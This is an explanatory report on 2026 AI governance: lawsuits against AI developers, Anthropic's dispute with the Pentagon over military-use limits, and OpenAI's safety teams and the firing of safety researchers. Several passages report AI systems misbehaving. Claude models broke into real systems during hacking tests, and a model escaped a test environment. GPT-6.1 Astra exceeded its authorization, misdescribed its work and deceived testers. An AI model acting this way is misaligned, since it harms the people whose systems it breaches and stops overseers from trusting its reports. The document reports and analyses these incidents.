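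The plaintiffs want two injunctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the complaint. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. A judge would need some way to decide whether a model was "more capable". The first injunction could block a release that made the public safer, for example if a new model was better at coding but worse at chemistry and less likely to hack its way out of a test.

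California judges can also decline a case under this law if ruling on it would require them to set complex policy. The companies will probably point out that California rejected the broader SB 1047 and chose disclosure rules instead. In 2018, a federal judge accepted the science of climate change but dismissed a nuisance suit by San Francisco and Oakland against five oil companies, saying the problem was for the other branches of government to address. An appeals court later set that ruling aside on jurisdictional grounds, but a judge asked to freeze an industry may still find the reasoning attractive.

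The request to stop everything is therefore likely to fail, even if the plaintiffs establish standing. A narrower order, such as one requiring a company to keep its test systems off the live internet, would be much easier to write and justify. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Meta declined to comment.

### Calls to slow down together

On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four providers in federal court in San Francisco (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers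 nationwide and say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less.

Federal antitrust law generally requires such plaintiffs to prove that the companies agreed with one another, that the agreement unreasonably restrained competition, and that the plaintiffs lost something as a result. The agreement doesn't have to be signed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that it was enough that film distributors knew of a proposal for joint action, went along with it and took part. The subscribers can describe the essay as the proposal and the replies as the acceptance.

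But the film distributors had also done what the proposal asked. A chief executive who calls a rival's idea good in writing has only expressed approval, not yet delayed anything. The subscribers would need evidence that the companies slowed down because of a common plan, and OpenAI had a separate reason for its September pause, saying it would resume training when it had better safeguards and alignment.

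The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This is weak evidence of a conspiracy because the signers were asking the government to support a global effort, and antitrust law largely protects joint requests to the government. The plaintiffs seem to accept this principle, since they do not object to companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

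Both sides can use Amodei's essay. He acknowledged possible antitrust problems and wrote that it would help if the government mediated such talks "or at least" enabled them. The subscribers can argue that he knew the risk and went ahead, while Anthropic can argue that he was still asking for permission to negotiate and so had not yet made a deal.

None of the companies had responded to the Associated Press by the day after the suit, but they will probably argue that coordinating on safety is lawful, as it often is. Competitors regularly write technical safety standards together, and courts generally accept this when the process is fair and the standards have technical merit. An agreement to run the same test for biological weapons before each release would fit this pattern fairly well.

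An agreement among AI companies simply to release models later would be hard to defend under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because antitrust law assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. AI companies would face the same problem if they argued that racing is dangerous. In 1969, the Justice Department also accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The AI companies would be delaying a hazard rather than a safety improvement, but the *Engineers* decision makes it hard to rely on that difference.

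Eleven days after the suit, leaders of all four companies signed the White House Accord and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A president's encouragement alone does not exempt such meetings from antitrust law, though Congress can. The Accord covers controls and audits rather than the speed of development, so it carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause.

The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so Anthropic's six-week training delay in November would be lawful under their theory if Anthropic made that decision independently. They argue that competition encourages responsibility, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety. The loss they are suing over, a less valuable chatbot subscription, is small compared with the danger he describes, but it is the kind of loss for which antitrust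 law lets customers sue.

### Will companies say less?

Plaintiffs now search the past statements of AI companies and their leaders, and they use the same material in conflicting ways. Florida and the nonprofits both cite Altman's remark about the end of the world in their complaints. The subscribers cite his public support for a slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement, and ten days later Florida was treating OpenAI's position as consent to an injunction. Anthropic's warning to investors shows that companies have noticed, and some of their lawyers already recommend vaguer language.

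There is no documented case of a leading AI company saying less about risks because of these suits, and what the companies have published since September suggests the opposite. Amodei wrote a second essay on slowing down. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in mid-October, about two weeks after Florida had used earlier ones against it. But this evidence covers only a few months, and outsiders can't tell how many warnings lawyers have removed from drafts.

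In a 2009 study of 827 shareholder suits over disclosure, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies tended to tell investors less after being sued. This gives some reason to expect AI companies to become more cautious later. If they do, they would probably cut back first on essays, interviews and research papers, which no law requires.

The three kinds of suit should also have different effects. Deception claims give companies a reason to stop reassuring customers and warn them more clearly, which would be an improvement. The antitrust case gives executives a reason to direct their calls for a slowdown to Congress rather than to each other, and the public would lose little if they did. The nonprofits' suit is most likely to discourage frank warnings, because it uses a person's honest estimate of danger as evidence against their employer. That effect may be small if a judge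 dismisses the suit early for lack of standing.

The bigger loss could be in employees' written records of safety problems. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, as admitting that it had "squeezed" the testing of GPT-4o and that this was "not the best way to do it". Safety staff who expect to be quoted in a lawsuit may raise problems in meetings instead of in writing, and an auditor or regulator who later checks the files would find no record of them.

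When a company repairs a product after an accident, courts generally don't let plaintiffs use the repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. No general rule gives the same protection to a company that publishes a frank estimate of its own product's dangers. Legislators could create such a rule, but plaintiffs would then lose some of the best evidence of what a company knew before someone got hurt.

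## Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for keeping to its stated limits on military use. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It has since won one court case over the punishment and lost another.

### Where Anthropic wrote the limits

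US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for them was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

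These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so if an analyst had used the model to compile profiles of thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add similar wording to all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

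The disagreement was therefore about legal uses that Anthropic would still refuse. Amodei (2026) gave an example in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of each person's life across the whole population.

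### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, pointing out that the threats were contradictory because they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

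The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that ban would have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

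The formal designation of March 3 was narrower. Government lawyers later told a court that it did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said a contractor could also use Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote the Pentagon's justification, a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. On March 4, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

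### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product and so deny its function |
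| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down, along with the contractor boycott and most agencies' bans | Designation upheld |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued that the company might tamper with the next version. Lin noted in her order that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and that Michael's memo did not explain why this testing would be inadequate.

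The appeals court took the risk from new versions more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as accepting that Anthropic has "noble intentions" but holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on this reading any of them could be given the label. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage but not a supplier that was open about its restrictions.

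Anthropic could be a risk under one law and not the other because the two laws define risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the definitions don't explain. The timing can't settle that disagreement, because Amodei rejected the contract term and published his reasons on the same day. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, which supports the appeals court. But in his announcement he attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in his memo Michael counted the company's hostility "through the press" as part of the risk. The breadth of the bans also favors Lin's view, since a dispute over weapons and surveillance gave the government little reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude.

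On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies can still use Claude.

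### Should a supplier decide?

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a company supplying technology the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work.

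To illustrate this worry, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit, which would be absurd during a missile attack. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. But the government could still wonder what Anthropic might object to next, and a government lawyer warned in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

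This is a good argument for buying a different model, but a much weaker one for calling Anthropic a security threat. The company accepted that the choice was the Pentagon's and offered to help it switch.

Amodei defended Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that current AI is not reliable enough to run them, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defense. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. The break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests, in which the models treated a real situation as an exercise, later gave his argument some support, because a weapon that made the same mistake could kill people. However, Anthropic has published no standard for deciding when a model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon may be better placed to test a model inside a weapon.

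A better model would make the surveillance problem worse. Anthropic argues that the law does not yet account for what AI can do with purchased data. Members of both parties in Congress have objected to the government buying this data, but Congress has not banned it. This could mean that the law is out of date, or that elected representatives have chosen to leave the practice legal. Either way, the government could still buy the data and analyze it with another company's product, so Anthropic was not overruling Congress by declining to help.

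### The cost of refusing

Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company after the designation, but government lawyers argued to Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The full $200 million equals about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

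Losing other customers was potentially much more expensive. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that if the bans took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue.

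Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. The figure in Lin's order is only a forecast, and she suspended the broadest measures on March 26, before most of the predicted damage could happen. The actual loss is probably far smaller, though no separate estimate of it is public.

When Amodei took the risk in February, Anthropic's revenue was about $14 billion a year, so losing $3 billion would have cut it by more than a fifth. By the third quarter, the company was earning $3 billion about every 16 days. The prospectus still warns of damage however the litigation ends, and Nolan notes that customers might demand extra contractual protections.

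Anthropic also gained some goodwill, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after the blacklisting. It is hard to know how much lasting revenue this brought, since many new users of a free app never pay.

The evidence on hiring is indirect. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals case. Anthropic recruits from this group, so the brief suggests that the refusal made it a more attractive employer to some of them, though it doesn't show that anyone changed jobs.

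### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI had banned all military use until January 2024. The agreement allowed use for "all lawful purposes", although OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two concerns and had written protections into the contract.

The weapons clause barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike. The clause therefore mostly repeated the Pentagon's own existing restrictions.

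OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". That seems too harsh. A model that runs only in the cloud can't operate inside a drone that has lost its connection, and OpenAI has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. But a filter can't easily detect whether a request to summarize someone's movements is part of a mass surveillance program.

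After OpenAI's deal, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% in a day, according to an estimate by Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On March 2, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and announced additional terms. These barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, and required a separate agreement before intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could use the service. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal on March 7.

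The additions cover the example Amodei had used, at least on paper, though the word "intentional" is open to interpretation. They also make it harder to explain the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as simply a refusal to accept limits on surveillance. Anthropic's stand may have helped Americans' privacy more through its rival's contract than through its own, because the Pentagon kept using the rival's models.

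### Google's pledge and why it lapsed

Google made a broader promise in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter that year against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract for the program. In June it published principles stating that it would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but that it would continue other work with the military.

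In February 2025, Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not rule out weapons. By that December, Google's Gemini had become the first model available on GenAI.mil.

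| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company ruled out | AI for weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms | Mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons | All military use until 2024; narrower limits in the 2026 contract |
| Where it wrote this down | Public principles | Usage policy that formed part of customer contracts | Usage policy, then a contract |
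| Who pressed for change | Staff in 2018; competition for AI leadership, by Google's account, in 2025 | The Pentagon | Users and staff, after the 2026 deal |
| What happened | Google dropped both promises in 2025 | Anthropic kept both and the Pentagon blacklisted it | OpenAI added terms on surveillance within three days |

Google could remove its pledge without anyone's approval by editing a web page. The employees who had won the pledge also had less influence by then. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and fired about 50 workers in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with Israel. The business Google might lose had also grown, because in 2022 the company had become one of four sharing a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion.

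Anthropic's limits were also easy to rewrite, and the Pentagon was offering to draft the new wording. But Amodei had argued for the limits in a long public essay in January, and Hegseth's deadline then forced him to either give way or refuse publicly, so Anthropic could no longer retreat quietly as Google had. The limits were also much narrower than Google's. Anthropic had already agreed to most of what the Pentagon wanted, including offensive cyber operations, so the remaining restrictions ruled out relatively little business.

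Anthropic's principles alone can't explain the outcome, because on the day Amodei met Hegseth, the company added conditions to its promise to pause dangerous development. Keeping the military limits put part of its revenue at risk but let it continue building and selling Claude. An unconditional pause could have led it to lose its place among the leading developers.

A smaller company might not have survived refusing the Pentagon's demand. Anthropic had many other customers and a model that parts of the government still wanted, and it won an injunction within a month. By April, White House officials were discussing its Mythos model with Amodei. If the September ruling stands, suppliers deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon demand will have to consider that the secretary can call them a security risk even when nobody doubts their motives.

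## OpenAI's safety teams: promises, departures and dismissals

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to research on controlling AI that is much smarter than people. The team it created for this research lasted only ten months, and people familiar with the team's work say it never got the promised computing power. No outsider pressed OpenAI to drop the promise, whereas the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times since the team ended, and in October 2026 it fired three safety researchers for reasons still in dispute.

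### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, so the plan depended on having the chips to do so.

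In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on this problem over the following four years.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check this promise, because the company didn't publish how much computing power it had secured, and "secured" could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The promise also had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year.

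Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and so had promised this research 20 units by July 2027. On an even schedule, it would have provided a little over 4 units by the time the team ended. If it planned to provide most of them in the last year, 1 unit by then might have been enough. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the 20 units would be 2% of it.

Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. That alone doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because more than three of the four years remained. More damagingly for OpenAI, they said the team got only a share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. If OpenAI meant to deliver the full amount by 2027, it had little reason to keep refusing a team so far below its share. The sources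 were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike resigned within days, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned the remaining members.

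OpenAI did not withdraw the promise. In a letter to US senators that summer, it wrote that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new research as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If it now counts that product work toward the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep. It has published no figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept the promise under either interpretation.

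### Later teams and the Head of Preparedness

| Team | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Learn to control superintelligent AI | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment | Explain and promote the company's mission | OpenAI formed it in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026 |
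| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from models and design safeguards | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. According to Fortune (2024), he suspected that those who left shared his belief that the company was close to building such AI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

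The Preparedness team lasted longest, under a series of leaders. In 2024, OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning (Fortune, 2025). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that July. By the following spring, he had stepped down and announced that he was "an intern" elsewhere in the company, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness, at a base salary of up to $555,000. The person hired would build tests of dangerous capabilities, work out how people might misuse them, oversee the design of safeguards and make sure that test results informed launch decisions. Altman added that the work would include gaining confidence in the safety of "systems that can self-improve".

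On February 3, 2026, Altman gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and wrote that there was little time to do the work (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

The Head of Preparedness can influence OpenAI's releases but cannot stop one. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, senior staff in the Safety Advisory Group review the test results and safeguards and make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. If tests showed that a model could help novices make a pathogen, the Head of Preparedness could argue for a High rating, and the framework would then require safeguards before release. Even if the Head of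 Preparedness thought those safeguards were too weak, the chief executive could accept the remaining risk and launch the model. These rules may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### A separate unit or safety staff in every team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI called the change "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

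OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for these subjects, so the dispute is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The spokesperson did not name a Head of Preparedness, so it is unclear what Scandinaro's post now covers.

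OpenAI has defended this kind of arrangement since 2024, when it closed its Superalignment team and said it was integrating the members more deeply into its research. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and close testing of models under development.

There is a decent argument for having safety researchers work alongside the people training a model. The researchers see problems early, when fixing them is easier, and may not need to compete with those people for chips. The Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of resources, but it still couldn't get what it asked for.

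The critics reply that, in Constantin's words, "no single team now holds the whole picture". Dangers can combine. One specialist might find a model's hacking ability tolerable, and another its knowledge of pathogens, without either considering whether the model could break into a laboratory to get what it needed. Researchers inside a product team may also find it harder to object to a launch that their own manager wants.

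All the specialists report to Jain, which partly answers the first objection. OpenAI's failure to pass the June 27 alert on to its leaders gives some support to both sides. Critics expect this sort of failure when safety work is scattered, but it happened before the reported breakup of the Preparedness team, so having a separate unit did not prevent it.

### What staff may say

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign would lose shares they had already earned, and OpenAI could take back the shares of anyone who signed and then broke the agreement. A researcher who left and then wrote that OpenAI had rushed a safety test could have lost a large part of several years' pay.

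Vox revealed these terms that month. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual.

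In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat printed the full text. The signers asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
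- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

About half of the signers stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for accusing the company of recklessness without giving many details. The complaint is fair for readers to make, but the signers were arguing that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more.

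The change to the exit agreements did not meet the last request. A former employee can now call OpenAI careless, but publishing an internal test result to prove it could still breach a duty of confidentiality. Kokotajlo also told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company's researchers could publish about risk, and that this had a "chilling effect".

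### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. These dismissals also centered on confidential information. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

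After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but didn't disclose what they had done.

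The researchers answered on October 8 with a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and with posts of their own. Their explanations differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.
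- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI's account and Korbak's can both be true. If he gave METR something that company rules required him to withhold, he mishandled information and also lost his job over his communication with METR. The disagreement is about those rules, which OpenAI calls clear. The researchers say that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing policies for it "in real time". OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules that applied during the summer, without revealing the information or discussing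 anyone's personnel file.

Wang doesn't deny opening the email, so her case depends on intent. An accidental click, promptly reported, would be a weak reason for dismissal on its own, but OpenAI's allegation of a pattern implies that it thinks there was more than that.

Outsiders don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether their cases were connected. Colleagues had also spread rumors that the three leaked details of OpenAI's Astra model to the press and shared a memo meant for the board. The researchers deny the leak and say OpenAI never raised the memo with them.

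The researchers are more worried that OpenAI will use the firings to justify restricting outside investigators. On September 12, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' access. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than the 20% one, because an evaluator can report whether it got the access. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. California's whistleblower rule doesn't cover staff reports to an outside evaluator like METR.

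### How safety staff can change a result

Safety staff can find a problem, build a safeguard, delay a release, go to the board or speak in public. Staff at OpenAI have done each of these in at least one documented case, with mixed results.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its tests showed the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because of this, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, a rating that required stronger safeguards. The framework set that requirement in advance, whereas the decision to let testing continue after the June 27 alert depended on the judgment of whoever was on call.

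Safeguards can also use a lot of computing power. The monitoring that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face break-in adds about 20% overhead, according to Constantin. The match with the 20% promised to Superalignment is a coincidence. OpenAI needs monitoring to run its models now, whereas Superalignment's research might have produced useful results years later, so monitoring is probably much easier to justify in a budget. Long-term work was still struggling for resources in early 2026, when MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* described internal projects competing with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals.

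OpenAI has spent months testing some models before release and been accused of rushing others. Florida's complaint alleges that it rushed testing of GPT-4o, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing, so a week could easily be too short. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible for tests it already knows how to run but less so for finding dangers nobody has thought of.

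Three months later, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, saying the model needed more safety tests. It released the model about three weeks after the planned date. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*).

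In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and how it described its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026).

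Here OpenAI canceled the launch of a named model, and its head of safety publicly explained why. But it is hard to know how much credit the safety staff deserve. A product manager might have made the same decision, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that month, with Florida suing it and Altman publicly supporting slower development.

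Going to the board has been riskier for employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. By his account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident and was formally warned for sending it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him that the memo was a major reason, and that it also accused him of leaking because he had shown a planning document to three outside researchers. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising concerns. There is no public evidence that the memo changed the company's security. The dispute closely resembles the one in 2026, because in both, staff said they had removed sensitive material before consulting outsiders, and OpenAI said they had mishandled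 information.

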